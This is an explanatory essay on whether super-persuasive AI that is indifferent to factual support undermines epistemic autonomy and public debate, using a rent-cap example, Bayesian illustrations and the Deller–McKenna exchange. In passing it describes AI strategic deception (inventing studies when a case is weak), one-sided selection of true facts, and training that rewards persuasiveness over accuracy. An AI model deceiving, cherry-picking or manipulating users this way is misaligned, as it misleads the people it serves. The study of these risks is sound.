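# Whether super-persuasive AI that ignores factual support threatens epistemic autonomy and public reasoning

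## What it means for persuasion to ignore factual support

Super-persuasive AI is AI that can change people's beliefs through communication far more effectively than the best human persuaders. Some philosophers and AI researchers fear that it could convince people of almost anything, whether or not the facts supported it, and so damage people's ability to form their own beliefs and a society's ability to settle questions by argument. Others expect it to help well-supported causes that lack money, or doubt that persuasion can ever be strong enough to matter much.

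The worry begins with chatbots' existing ability to argue for either side of a question on request. Suppose a city council is considering a cap on rents. A tenants' union asks a chatbot for the best case in favour and gets a fluent brief about families who could stay near their schools and jobs. An hour later, a landlords' association asks the same chatbot for the best case against and gets an equally fluent brief about flats that owners would take off the market. Each group then uses the chatbot to persuade undecided residents, one conversation at a time. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna observes that ChatGPT will argue, on request, that eating meat is wrong, that it is unproblematic, or that it is morally right. McKenna compares such a system to a sophist in the popular sense, an "arguer for hire" who makes a case for a conclusion without endorsing it.

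It isn't obvious what, if anything, is wrong here. Human lawyers and speechwriters do much the same for a living.

### Persuasion and manipulation

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as an intentional and successful attempt to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person keeps some measure of freedom. Failed attempts and accidental influence therefore don't count. If someone drops an opinion after overhearing a stranger's phone call, the stranger hasn't persuaded her.

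Rational persuasion is narrower. The philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, whom McKenna quotes, give four conditions. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if:

1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it;
3. B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons;
4. A intends all of the above.

The third condition rules out accidental side effects. If the landlords' arguments irritate a resident into looking up housing data herself, and the data turn her against the cap, the landlords did not rationally persuade her. The fourth condition is hard to apply to AI because many philosophers doubt that a chatbot intends anything. McKenna therefore treats the chatbot as a persuasive technology, like radio or television, and looks for the intention in whoever deploys it. In the rent case, the persuaders are the union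 and the association.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, often covertly. Authors disagree about whether it is a kind of persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on the large language models behind chatbots, count manipulation as a form of persuasion. They do so partly for a practical reason, which is that a person or system instructed to change somebody's opinion will probably use both. The broader definition also suits the question of whether AI persuasion ignores the facts, because it doesn't specify how someone's mind was changed.

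### Persuasive power and truth-sensitivity

Discussions of persuasive AI often run two quantities together. Persuasive power is how often, or how far, a persuader moves people towards the claim it argues for. Truth-sensitivity is the degree to which a persuader succeeds more often for true claims than for false ones. A simple way to express truth-sensitivity is as a ratio:

truth-sensitivity = success rate for true claims ÷ success rate for false claims

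A ratio of 1 means truth makes no difference. The success rates below are invented to show how the two quantities can combine.

| Persuader | Power | Truth-sensitivity | True claims | False claims | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gifted teacher whose demonstrations work only if the theory is right | High | High | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| A spellbinding speaker who can carry a crowd either way | High | Low | 80% | 80% | 1 |
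| A careful but dull expert | Low | High | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| A leaflet that most households throw away | Low | Low | 8% | 8% | 1 |

Suppose a teacher and a speaker are equally persuasive when their claims are true, but only the speaker is just as persuasive when they are false. Being convinced by the teacher is therefore evidence that a claim is true, while being convinced by the speaker is mainly evidence of the speaker's skill. This contrast underlies *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophical paper about AI that is "super-persuasive but not super-truthful". The main risk it discusses is undercutting defeat, in which a belief loses its justification because its source proves unreliable, even without evidence that the belief is false.

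A persuader's power and its truth-sensitivity are not fully independent. A persuader that could convince anybody of anything would succeed 100% of the time with both true and false claims, so the ratio of its success rates would be 1. Short of that extreme, whether extra power helps true and false claims equally is an empirical question.

A policy claim such as "the city should cap rents" isn't true or false in the way that a statement about last year's rents is. The nearest equivalent to truth for such a claim is factual support, meaning the true, relevant evidence for it taken together with the evidence against it. McKenna calls it a truism that a huge number of disputed questions have good arguments on more than one side. If the evidence on rent caps is balanced, a chatbot that argues both sides equally well is no cause for alarm. It becomes a problem if the evidence favours one side and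 the chatbot still moves residents just as far towards the other.

### Three ways to ignore factual support

The crudest way to ignore factual support is to lie. Jones and Bergen cite a standard definition of lying as stating something one does not believe so that someone else will believe it. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions, so Jones and Bergen look at behaviour instead. They use the term strategic deception for cases where a system that can produce true output produces false output when its instructions or rewards favour doing so. A chatbot that invents a housing study whenever a client's case is weak would be an example. A hallucination (a falsehood that a model generates without any such pattern) also misleads people, but it doesn't reliably move them toward the client's position.

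A persuader can also be indifferent to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit". Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose, and some of it may well be true. Frankfurt was describing people who don't much care about the truth. McKenna points out that a chatbot without mental states would be indifferent more literally, since it would have no attitude towards the truth at all.

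A persuader can also choose only the true facts that help their case. McKenna describes a historian who argues for a favourite figure by picking flattering facts. The historian may say nothing false, and may even be engaged in rational persuasion, but is still being manipulative. Jones and Bergen likewise cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

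Mitchell and Douglas's conditions help to explain why. If a reason has to be a fact, an invented study gives the resident no reason, and lying fails the second condition. But a brief of accurate findings, all from one side, can meet all four conditions. A sincere arguer can also mislead. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) starts with an arguer who believes a thesis, considers it justifiable, and knows of further information that is factually correct. If the arguer leaves that information out, the listener gets a distorted view of the evidence, even if the thesis is true.

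Selection is also the hardest of these to catch. A fact-checker who goes through the landlords' brief line by line may find no error, because the fault is in what the brief leaves out, and only a reader who knows the rest of the evidence can see that. Selection can begin even before the facts are gathered. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, has an account of persuasion that includes cases where someone chooses which true facts to look for based on the conclusion they want.

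### Indifferent persuaders and indifferent effects

Lying, bullshit and selection all describe what a persuader does. They don't settle what happens to the audience.

A barrister who argues for whichever side pays may not care who is right, but her success can still depend on it. She may win more often when her client is right, because such clients tend to have better documents and witnesses, and because opposing counsel can attack the weak points in a case. Conversely, a physician may care only about getting things right, yet be so admired that her patients believe her just as readily when she is mistaken.

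The argument that super-persuasive AI is dangerous requires that a chatbot would move residents' beliefs about as far when the evidence is against a claim as when it is in favour. Showing that the chatbot has no stake in rent caps is easy but proves little, and McKenna notes that having a stake is sometimes what leads people to lie. The requirement could fail for several reasons. The better-supported side may have more good material to use. Residents may check what they hear, or hear from the other side. Developers may train their systems to refuse to argue for falsehoods. Each of these would make the chatbot's effects more sensitive to truth, though the chatbot would be just as indifferent as before.

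### Epistemic autonomy and public reasoning

Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs by their own assessment of reasons. To be useful, the notion must include reasoned choices about whom to trust. People owe much of their knowledge to others, as McKenna stresses, and most people cannot come close to complete intellectual independence on most questions. A patient with a tumour, for example, can choose a doctor for his qualifications, his record and the agreement of a second doctor. If she learned that a drug company paid him for each prescription, she would trust him less. She exercises epistemic autonomy by assessing the doctor, even though she does not assess the biology.

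Giving people reasons usually respects this capacity. In the doctoral dissertation *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) treats giving reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising someone's rational agency. Jones and Bergen report a test for whether influence preserves autonomy. After rational persuasion, a person understands how and why her belief changed and endorses the new belief, whereas a person who discovers she was manipulated feels "played".

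One-sided selection is a problem for this test. A resident who has heard only the landlords' accurate findings can name the ones that changed her mind, and she will endorse the change until she hears what the brief left out. McKenna separates the kind of persuasion someone uses from the rationality of the resulting change. For example, a viewer can respond rationally to a nearly wordless film about factory farming even if it states no reasons. The resident also responds rationally to what she has been told. So a persuader's effects can be insensitive to truth even when no listener makes a mistake in reasoning.

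Public reasoning is the exchange of arguments and evidence by which a society forms opinions and justifies collective decisions. No resident could assemble every argument about rent caps, so residents share the work and rely on newspapers, think tanks, universities and one another. McKenna calls the resulting stock a "marketplace of arguments" and hopes it will hold a representative sample, with the central arguments on every side and the weaker ones in proportion. Actual debates often fall short of this, and people who disagree about an issue will also disagree about what a representative sample would contain.

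Public reasoning can go wrong even when individuals reason well. If one side floods the council's consultation with thousands of competent submissions, every councillor may weigh each one sensibly and still base the decision on a skewed sample. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a risk to humanity's collective capacity to reason well and form accurate beliefs.

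### What counts as super-persuasive

People use the term "super-persuasion" loosely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, collects two well-known examples: in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence, and in October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that he too might fall victim to "super persuasive super intelligences". The newsletter Import AI (2026) put "superpersuasion" in the headline of an issue that covered a much more specific finding by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that AI systems beat expert human persuaders in written conversation. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* sets a higher bar of capabilities far beyond those of humans, and predicts that AI will reach it within the lifetimes of people now living.

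A post for Forethought offers a scale. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, sets out four tiers, which Linch admits are crude:

- the median human;
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation;
- the peak of human ability, for which the examples include Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion;
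- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than the human peak in several important dimensions.

Only the last of these matches "super-persuasive" in the strict sense. Linch's best guess, with moderate uncertainty, places current systems between the median human and the median professional. This seems to conflict with an AI that beats experts, mostly because Linch uses "persuasion" more broadly than Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested text conversations. Linch also counts holding people's attention, reshaping their preferences, building relationships over months, moving whole populations and inventing new ideologies. Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of such effects in the world than to laboratory results.

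The tiers rank persuasive power without regard to truth. Forethought's definition excludes only the fully unbiased and unselected presentation of fact, so an AI that changed a million minds with perfectly neutral encyclopedia articles would not rank on this scale. Anything more slanted counts, whether its claims are true or false.

### How a chatbot comes to argue a side, and how researchers measure the effect

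The simplest method is to instruct the model. The landlords' association tells the model in a few lines to persuade residents to oppose the cap, and the model complies. It can do so because its training text contains vast amounts of human argument and it has learned what kind of text tends to follow such a request.

Developers can also make a model more persuasive through post-training, which is further training after the initial training. Jones and Bergen describe two ways to do this. A developer can train the model on collections of human persuasion attempts, or use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that change readers' minds. If the reward depends only on how far readers' views move, training favours whatever moves them, accurate or not. Jones and Bergen warn that a model could learn to exploit weak spots in people's vigilance that its makers don't understand. A developer who also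 wants accuracy has to build it into the training.

To measure a persuasive effect, researchers usually run a randomised experiment. Suppose residents rate their support for the rent cap from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign half of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for the cap and the other half, the control group, to chat about something unrelated. Afterwards the first group averages 58 and the control group 50, so the persuasive effect is 8 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the conversation is the likely cause of the gap. Some experiments measure behaviour instead of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers by how much participants donated to Save the Children from a bonus, which Import AI reports was £1.

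An effect of 8 points measures a persuader's power but not its truth-sensitivity. To measure truth-sensitivity, researchers need a second comparison in which the same persuader argues for true claims with some people and false claims with others, on questions whose answers the researchers know. Attitude scales are awkward for this purpose because, as McKenna explains, psychologists treat an attitude as a favourable or unfavourable evaluation that rests on some mixture of beliefs, feelings and past behaviour. A resident who moves from 50 to 58 may have learned a fact about housing, or may just feel more warmly towards tenants.

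Researchers can also count the fact-checkable claims the persuader makes in each conversation, a figure known as claim density, and calculate what share is accurate. A high share is evidence against lying and careless invention, but not against selective use of facts, since a chatbot could make only accurate claims while telling each resident only half of what is known.

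## The argument that being convinced stops being evidence

Someone who thinks through an argument and is convinced usually takes this as a sign that the conclusion is true. That is reasonable as long as good arguments convince her more often than bad ones do. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller (2026), a doctoral student in philosophy at Cambridge, argues that AI could make bad arguments convince her at least as often. He thinks this would harm people even when their beliefs are true. Someone could reach a true conclusion through a good argument and still not know it, because bad arguments would have convinced her just as easily.

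### Why AI might become persuasive without becoming truthful

Deller bases his forecast of super-persuasion on scaling laws, the fairly regular improvements that AI models show as developers use more computing power and more efficient methods. He doubts that truthfulness will keep pace because of how models are trained. As McKenna (2026) summarises his reasoning in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on the paper, people can tell when something has persuaded them but often lack the knowledge to tell whether it is true.

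Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give better answers about housing policy. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A rater knows which answer she found more convincing, but unless she knows the research on rent caps, she can't tell which answer describes it correctly. Her preferences reward both accuracy and persuasiveness when she understands the topic, but only persuasiveness when she doesn't. Training can therefore reward persuasiveness alone without anyone at the company intending it, and this will happen on more topics as models come to know more than their raters.

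The argument is weaker where claims can be tested without relying on a person's impression. A computer can check a mathematical proof, a program either runs or fails, and a forecast of next year's rents will turn out right or wrong. In such cases, developers can train directly for correctness. But Deller is mostly concerned with contested subjects such as politics and ethics, which offer few tests of this kind. Honesty that a model learns on checkable questions might carry over to these subjects, but it would be hard to tell. In recent persuasion studies, the methods that most increased persuasive impact also lowered factual accuracy, according to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre España.

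Deller calls an argument "infelicitous" if its conclusion is false or if it gives no good reason to believe its conclusion, so the term includes bad arguments for true claims. He expects AI to become able to produce persuasive infelicitous arguments for any conclusion.

### What being convinced is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what would be lost. In terms of odds, the rule is:

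odds after being convinced = odds before × (chance of being convinced if the claim is true ÷ chance of being convinced if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the truth-sensitivity ratio from the previous section. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a human persuader argues for it. She convinces you 60% of the time when her claims are true and 20% of the time when they are false. You are therefore three times as likely to be convinced if the claim is true, so being convinced raises the odds that it is true from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, she would convince you of 60 true claims and 20 false ones, so 60 of those 80 beliefs would be correct.

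If an AI takes her place and convinces you 95% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1, and you learn nothing about the claim from being convinced. Your estimate should stay at 50%, even though you feel more certain.

The mixed case is the important one for Deller. Suppose half the arguments you meet come from people like the human persuader and half from the AI, and you can't tell which are which. An argument for a true claim then convinces you 77.5% of the time (the average of 60% and 95%), and an argument for a false claim convinces you 57.5% of the time (the average of 20% and 95%). Being convinced now raises your probability from 50% to only about 57%. The human persuader is as good a guide as before, but you have lost most of the benefit of listening to her because you can't pick her out.

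The size of this loss depends on how much better human persuaders did when arguing for the truth, and people may overrate that advantage. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked people to record true and false video messages about news events. The senders wrongly expected the truthful messages to be more persuasive. If the human persuader really succeeded 44% of the time with true claims and 40% with false ones, being convinced by her would have raised your probability only to 52%, and AI would have little to destroy. But in an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped language models.

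### Losing a reason without gaining a counter-reason

Philosophers distinguish two ways in which new information can undermine a belief. For example, a nurse reads 39°C on a thermometer and concludes that a patient has a fever. If a second, reliable thermometer reads 37°C, she has evidence that her conclusion is false, which is called rebutting defeat. If she instead discovers that the first thermometer is stuck at 39°C, she loses her reason for thinking the patient has a fever but gains no evidence that he does not, which is called undercutting defeat.

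In the Bayesian example, learning that the argument came from the AI takes you from 75% back to your starting 50%, whereas a rebuttal could take you below 50%. So undercutting defeat removes only what the argument added. If a resident already had good grounds for her view of rent caps, perhaps from years of managing flats, she keeps those grounds after learning that an unreliable chatbot wrote the brief she read.

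The mere possibility of error doesn't do this kind of damage. A nurse can still rely on thermometers even though any one of them might be stuck. According to McKenna, Deller distinguishes his argument from that sort of general scepticism. He claims that a large proportion of the persuasive arguments from which people form their beliefs will in fact be infelicitous. He compares this to the jewellery trade. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conducted heat, and the test worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a stone that also passes it. A single moissanite in a laboratory would not have undermined the test, but once the market was full of them, passing it no longer showed that a stone was a diamond.

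### What the argument needs

The argument depends on four conditions:

1. AI has persuasive power far above the human range.
2. Its truth-sensitivity is low, so it succeeds about as often with false claims as with true ones.
3. Its use is wide enough for its arguments to make up a large share of those people meet.
4. People can neither tell its arguments from other arguments nor check them independently.

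Each row of the table relaxes one condition, while the human persuader stays at 60% and 20% and the starting odds stay even. The possibility of independent checking needs a longer discussion, which is at the end of this section.

| Case | AI success, true claims | AI success, false claims | AI share of arguments | Probability once convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 95% | 95% | 1 in 2 | 57% |
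| The AI has little power | 5% | 5% | 1 in 2 | 72% |
| The AI is truth-sensitive | 95% | 20% | 1 in 2 | 79% |
| Few people use the AI | 95% | 95% | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| You can tell the sources apart | 95% | 95% | 1 in 2 | 75% if human, 50% if AI |

An AI with little power to persuade does little harm even if it is completely indifferent to truth, because it is rarely the reason anyone is convinced. If an AI is both highly persuasive and sensitive to truth, being convinced becomes better evidence than it was when only humans argued, and people also believe more true things.

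If you can tell human arguments from AI ones, you can give the human arguments full weight and ignore the rest. That is hard in practice, even with honest labels, because people pass arguments on. A resident reads an AI-written brief, finds it convincing, and repeats its main points at a council meeting in her own words. The argument seems to the councillors to come from a neighbour, and they would need to know where she got it to discount it properly.

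### Power or quantity

McKenna accepts that beliefs formed from AI-generated arguments face a defeater, but thinks Deller has misidentified its cause. In McKenna's view, AI only has to match the persuasiveness of good human arguments, provided it can produce them at almost no cost and in numbers that nobody could properly scrutinise. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a forecast or assume that persuasion will improve with scale as other abilities do. That assumption is doubtful because persuasion also depends on how the audience reacts. McKenna's version also fits the diamond case at least as well, since the heat test became unreliable because so many moissanite stones passed it, and it would have made no difference if they had passed by a wider margin.

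The Bayesian example supports McKenna to a surprising extent. Suppose that for every human argument you meet *r* arguments from a persuader indifferent to truth, each of which convinces you with probability *q*. Then:

probability once convinced = (0.6 + *rq*) ÷ (0.8 + 2*rq*)

The formula depends only on the product of power and quantity, so more of one can make up for less of the other. If an AI has a 95% success rate and makes one argument for every human argument, your probability that the claim is true ends up at 57%. An AI with a 40% success rate, which is the human persuader's average over true and false claims, has the same effect with about 2.4 arguments for every human one. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, an AI that makes one argument per human argument can't lower your probability below 57%. Ten arguments per human argument at the 40% rate would lower it to 52%.

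But the formula assumes that the persuader is indifferent to truth, and producing more arguments doesn't make a persuader indifferent. If the extra arguments were as truth-sensitive as the human persuader's, being convinced would still take you to 75%, even if you met ten thousand more of them. McKenna infers that, since AI arguments will support incompatible conclusions, many of them will be infelicitous. But human arguments already support incompatible conclusions. McKenna says that intellectuals constantly disagree with one another, so they must often be persuasive and wrong. McKenna thinks Deller can avoid dismissing all of the intellectuals' work only by pointing out how slowly people produce arguments.

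McKenna needs a link from quantity to lower truth-sensitivity, and the commentary suggests one. People have some capacity for epistemic vigilance, which means they look for signs that a source is mistaken or doesn't have their interests at heart, and a large number of arguments could overwhelm it. A resident who reads two briefs on rent caps may spot the weak one. If she gets two hundred, she can't, and weak briefs persuade her as easily as strong ones. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how readers behave, and an overwhelmed reader might instead read three briefs carefully or ignore them all. So in either version the argument needs low truth-sensitivity, though it is much less clear that it needs superhuman power.

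Some experimental evidence fits McKenna's emphasis on volume. The newsletter article *Believe Me* reports that AI lost its lead over elite debaters and professional fundraisers when researchers held it to human speed and human-length answers. But the researchers limited volume within a single conversation, whereas McKenna is concerned with the total across a society.

### Stay open or stop listening

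Someone who lives among arguments like those in the mixed case seems to have two options, and both are bad.

She can go on as before and believe whatever convinces her. When only humans argued, she accepted 60% of the true claims she heard and 20% of the false ones. Now she accepts 77.5% of the true claims and 57.5% of the false ones. She gains some true beliefs, but she also accepts almost three times as many false claims as before, and whoever runs the AI can choose many of them for her. If she hasn't noticed the change, she will also be overconfident, treating each new belief as 75% likely to be true when it is only 57% likely.

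Or she can stop listening. She then avoids the false claims but also misses the true ones, including those that careful people support with good evidence.

Deller reaches the same dilemma by considering epistemic vigilance, the natural suspicion that critics might say will protect people from super-persuasive AI. According to McKenna, Deller answers that if vigilance lets the AI's arguments through, the original argument stands, and if it is strict enough to keep them out, it also keeps out good arguments and leaves people without knowledge anyway. This answer overlooks the possibility that vigilance blocks more bad arguments than good ones. Deller can't just rule that out, because if vigilance worked this way, the AI's truth-sensitivity would not be low. The dilemma therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that people can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

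A careful reasoner who knew the proportions could instead set her confidence at 57%, neither letting the argument steer her nor ignoring it. She would be well calibrated, but a councillor who has to vote on the rent cap gets almost no help from an argument that moves her from 50% to 57%.

Many people already live with the second option on subjects they don't know well. A sensible layperson who hears a stranger's clever case for an unfamiliar medical theory often sets it aside and looks at who is speaking instead, because she knows that a clever stranger could have made her believe almost anything about it. Experts can be more open in their own fields, and much intellectual progress depends on this openness. When a good argument convinces a specialist, that is fairly strong evidence that the argument is right, so she can take a strange new idea seriously and change her mind quickly.

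Experts therefore have the most to lose. Suppose true claims in her field convince an expert 60% of the time and false ones only 5%. If she starts at even odds, being convinced raises the probability that a claim is true to 92%. If half the arguments she meets come from a persuader that succeeds 95% of the time whether or not its claims are true, that figure falls to 61%. For a layperson whose rates are 50% and 40%, it falls only from 56% to 52%. The expert might then reasonably start to behave like a layperson, changing her mind rarely and for reasons that have little to do with the truth. In the sciences, *The sophist in the server* describes early versions of the problem, such as plausible data patterns that match no experiment and relationships that are elegant but biochemically impossible. It adds that systems which check for inconsistencies or demand explicit justification produce more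 careful output.

One objection is that the scenario can't arise, because an AI able to persuade experts of anything would have more expertise than they do, leaving no human experts to corrupt. But a system with accurate information about a subject may still produce arguments that don't reflect it, like the barrister with a weak case. Even people who had handed every question over to AI would still have to decide which system to believe, presumably by listening to arguments.

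The dilemma might also change how people see themselves. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* argues that citizens who can no longer believe their own eyes because of realistic AI fakes come to doubt their own capacities as well as other people. The same could happen with arguments. Someone who has repeatedly been convinced by arguments that turned out to be worthless may conclude that she is bad at judging them, when they have just become harder to judge.

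### When people want to be convinced

In the cases so far, the persuader has chosen the conclusion. The second harm Deller describes concerns cases where the listener chooses it. Motivated reasoning is the habit of looking for reasons to believe what one already wants to believe. It is normally limited because most people need some presentable case for their opinions, and finding one for a bad opinion takes work. A landlord who would like to think that rent caps always fail has to put up with awkward facts until he finds something that explains them away.

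A highly persuasive chatbot takes over that work. He tells it what he would like to be true, and it gives him a polished defence and answers each awkward fact. If he is still uneasy, he can ask for another defence. The philosopher Dan Williams has studied how people supply justifications for beliefs that others want to keep, in what he calls rationalization markets. His interview with Hear This Idea, *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, covers both these markets and persuasive AI. AI would make such justifications almost free. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, an openly speculative piece, describes an extreme case in which AI helps people preserve false beliefs indefinitely.

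This can feel like thinking for oneself. *Playing with the dials of belief*, a paper about AI and delusions, describes how "doing your own research" has moved from browsing among like-minded people to long conversations with a chatbot that shapes the user's thinking along the way. The user asks the questions and chooses what to follow up, which can seem like greater epistemic autonomy. In the landlord's case, he has also fixed the answer in advance.

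Labels don't protect him, because he already knows he is talking to an AI, and he doesn't want to check anything. But the same ability can also be used against motivated reasoning. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and many participants held those beliefs less firmly afterwards. So this part of Deller's argument depends heavily on whether people mostly use chatbots that take their side.

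### A well-meaning AI that is wrong

The conditions can be met without a malicious actor, or even a client with an interest to defend. For example, developers might build an AI that really does try to help people, and people might ask it how they ought to live or what a good future would be. The AI might then give them a badly mistaken system of ethics, supported by arguments so persuasive that nobody can resist them.

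The same kind of training as in the housing example could cause this if the raters were professional philosophers. The model would learn to write what they find convincing, whether or not it is correct. Formal proof would help with some questions, but people who disagree about ethics usually disagree about the premises, which a proof has to assume. *Risks from AI persuasion* includes a similar comment, that the bigger danger may come after people have solved AI alignment in some narrow sense but are still not "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasion from distorting their own reflection.

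Human philosophers have no known answers to check their theories against, and they have convinced people of bad ideas before. Their failure to convince one another has limited the damage, because a mistaken theory survives alongside its rivals and later generations can go back to them. An AI that convinced everybody would remove those rivals, and if people had acted on its advice in ways they could not undo, finding the error later would do little to help.

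### Are AI arguments still reasons?

McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?*, written before Deller's paper appeared, discusses what it calls the Rationality Argument. This is the claim that people who change their minds because of persuasive AI do so irrationally, or less rationally than they otherwise would.

McKenna quickly rejects the simple version of this argument. Suppose a chatbot gives someone many good arguments for lowering taxes on the very rich. She thinks them over and becomes less confident that those taxes should rise. She has updated on new evidence, and it is hard to see what is irrational about that. A good argument is good whoever or whatever wrote it. Participants' accounts in *Just the Facts* are consistent with this view. Among 584 participants whose conspiracy beliefs had weakened, most credited the tailored facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness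 or expertise. People's reports of what changed their minds aren't always reliable, but *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested the question experimentally. It found no evidence that describing the AI as a human expert changed how persuasive it was, which also suggests that the content of the messages persuaded people.

The Bayesian example has a problem because it considers only whether a listener is convinced. A person who has followed an argument also knows its premises and logic. If she can see for herself that the premises are true and the logic is sound, it doesn't matter how many false claims the same source could have convinced her of.

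Usually she can't see all of that. An argument about taxes relies on figures for growth and revenue, and most readers have to take them on trust. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines "persuasion via trust" as a simple act of persuasion in which one person believes something because another has said it. Most arguments on public questions contain many small acts of this kind. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) makes a similar point about experts, who have limited time and soon struggle to judge work outside their specialism. They need evidence about the author to decide what to read and how closely to check it.

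McKenna considers this stronger version of the Rationality Argument, based on the credibility of sources, and replies that humans are unreliable too. They lie, make mistakes and obfuscate. In the essay *The Dark Arts*, for example, a competitive debater describes telling an opponent that handing the Arctic to Russia would make a nuclear first strike possible, a claim he had made up on the spot and calls ridiculous. It worked because the opponent knew nothing about Russian nuclear doctrine or hypersonic missiles and had no time to look them up. McKenna says the argument fails unless AI is typically much less trustworthy than people like this.

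One could still make the more modest claim that beliefs formed with AI are less rational than they might have been. McKenna asks what the alternative is, given how much everyone relies on others. Discussing the fall of the Gaddafi regime with a very well-informed and honest friend would be better than reading a chatbot's summary, but such friends are rare, and discussing it with an ill-informed and dishonest friend would be worse.

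These replies succeed against the claim that AI arguments are suspect just because an AI produced them. Against Deller, they mostly show that he has to explain why AI's persuasiveness would be less closely tied to truth than people's is, and his account of training tries to do that. McKenna also makes the case easier by setting aside bad actors and asking about one person and one chatbot, whereas Deller asks about everybody's arguments at once. McKenna largely agrees with Deller on that broader question in the later commentary.

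### Whether checking restores warrant

The nurse with a stuck thermometer can still find out whether her patient has a fever by using another thermometer. Similarly, someone convinced by an unreliable source can look for independent evidence. Suppose she has a check that comes back positive for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A positive result raises her confidence from the 50% where the indifferent AI left it to 82%, which is higher than an unchecked human argument would have raised it. Independent evidence can therefore repair undercutting defeat. The AI may even have helped by suggesting a claim worth checking.

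But in this example, only the check gives her evidence about whether the claim is true, so it has to be reliable, and it can fail in several ways. A stuck thermometer shows the same reading however many times anyone checks it. Likewise, if she checks the AI's claim by searching the web, and the pages she finds come from the same kind of AI, they will support the claim whether or not it is true. She then has two convincing sources, but the claim is still only 50% likely to be true.

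Another AI might do the checking, but it can be swayed too. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three AI models debate what was wrong with plants in photographs and counted how often each model's reasoning changed another's verdict. Grok-4.20 changed the verdict of another model, Qwen-VL, 324 times and revised its own in only 1.3% of cases, yet it was among the least accurate of the three. Debate corrected some errors, but a model's influence on the others was no guide to its accuracy.

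People also skip checks they could make. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without evaluating it independently. This bias leads people to act on the machine's mistakes and to overlook problems it failed to detect. Even a diligent person has time to check only a small fraction of what she hears.

Finally, many checks test the wrong thing. Fact-checking won't expose a one-sided brief, and sometimes the dispute is over what explains the facts. Both sides may agree that fewer new flats went up after a neighbouring city capped its rents. The landlords say the cap scared off builders, while the tenants' union blames interest rates, which rose the same year. A super-persuasive AI could convince the council of either explanation without stating a checkable falsehood. To choose between them, the council would need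 a research project comparing that city with others where interest rates rose and rents stayed uncapped.

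## The argument that public debate loses its link to evidence

A group can judge a question better than most of its members, so damage to individual judgement does not necessarily damage public debate to the same degree. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, explained why this happens in simple votes. Suppose 101 residents vote on a question where the evidence favours one answer, and each has only a 57% chance of picking it. If their mistakes are independent, the majority picks that answer about 92% of the time, because most of the mistakes cancel out.

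If a persuader wins 15 of the 101 over to the worse-supported answer while the other 86 vote as before, the majority's chance of being right drops to about 37%. If rival persuaders had instead confused those 15 so that they voted at random, the chance would still be about 89%. Public debate can withstand a lot of poor individual judgement, but it is damaged much more by persuasion that moves many people the same way regardless of the evidence.

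### Why the better argument should win

People also talk before they vote, which should help them decide. Argyle (2025), in the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes the ideal with a phrase from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the "unforced force of the better argument". In this ideal, voters and policymakers consider the evidence for a range of views and change their minds because of it, not because of threats, status or money.

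Public debate can test claims even if nobody taking part is impartial. In a debate over rent caps, landlords and tenants each have good reason to look for mistakes in the other side's case. Anyone who finds a mistake can tell everyone else, so each resident benefits from checks she could not have made herself. Claims backed by good evidence should survive these checks more often than claims that aren't.

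Argyle adds that the process works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. It also requires that claims lose support when someone exposes flaws in them. A super-persuasive chatbot could explain those flaws away so well that residents kept believing the claims, and the tenants could lose even if they found every mistake in the landlords' brief.

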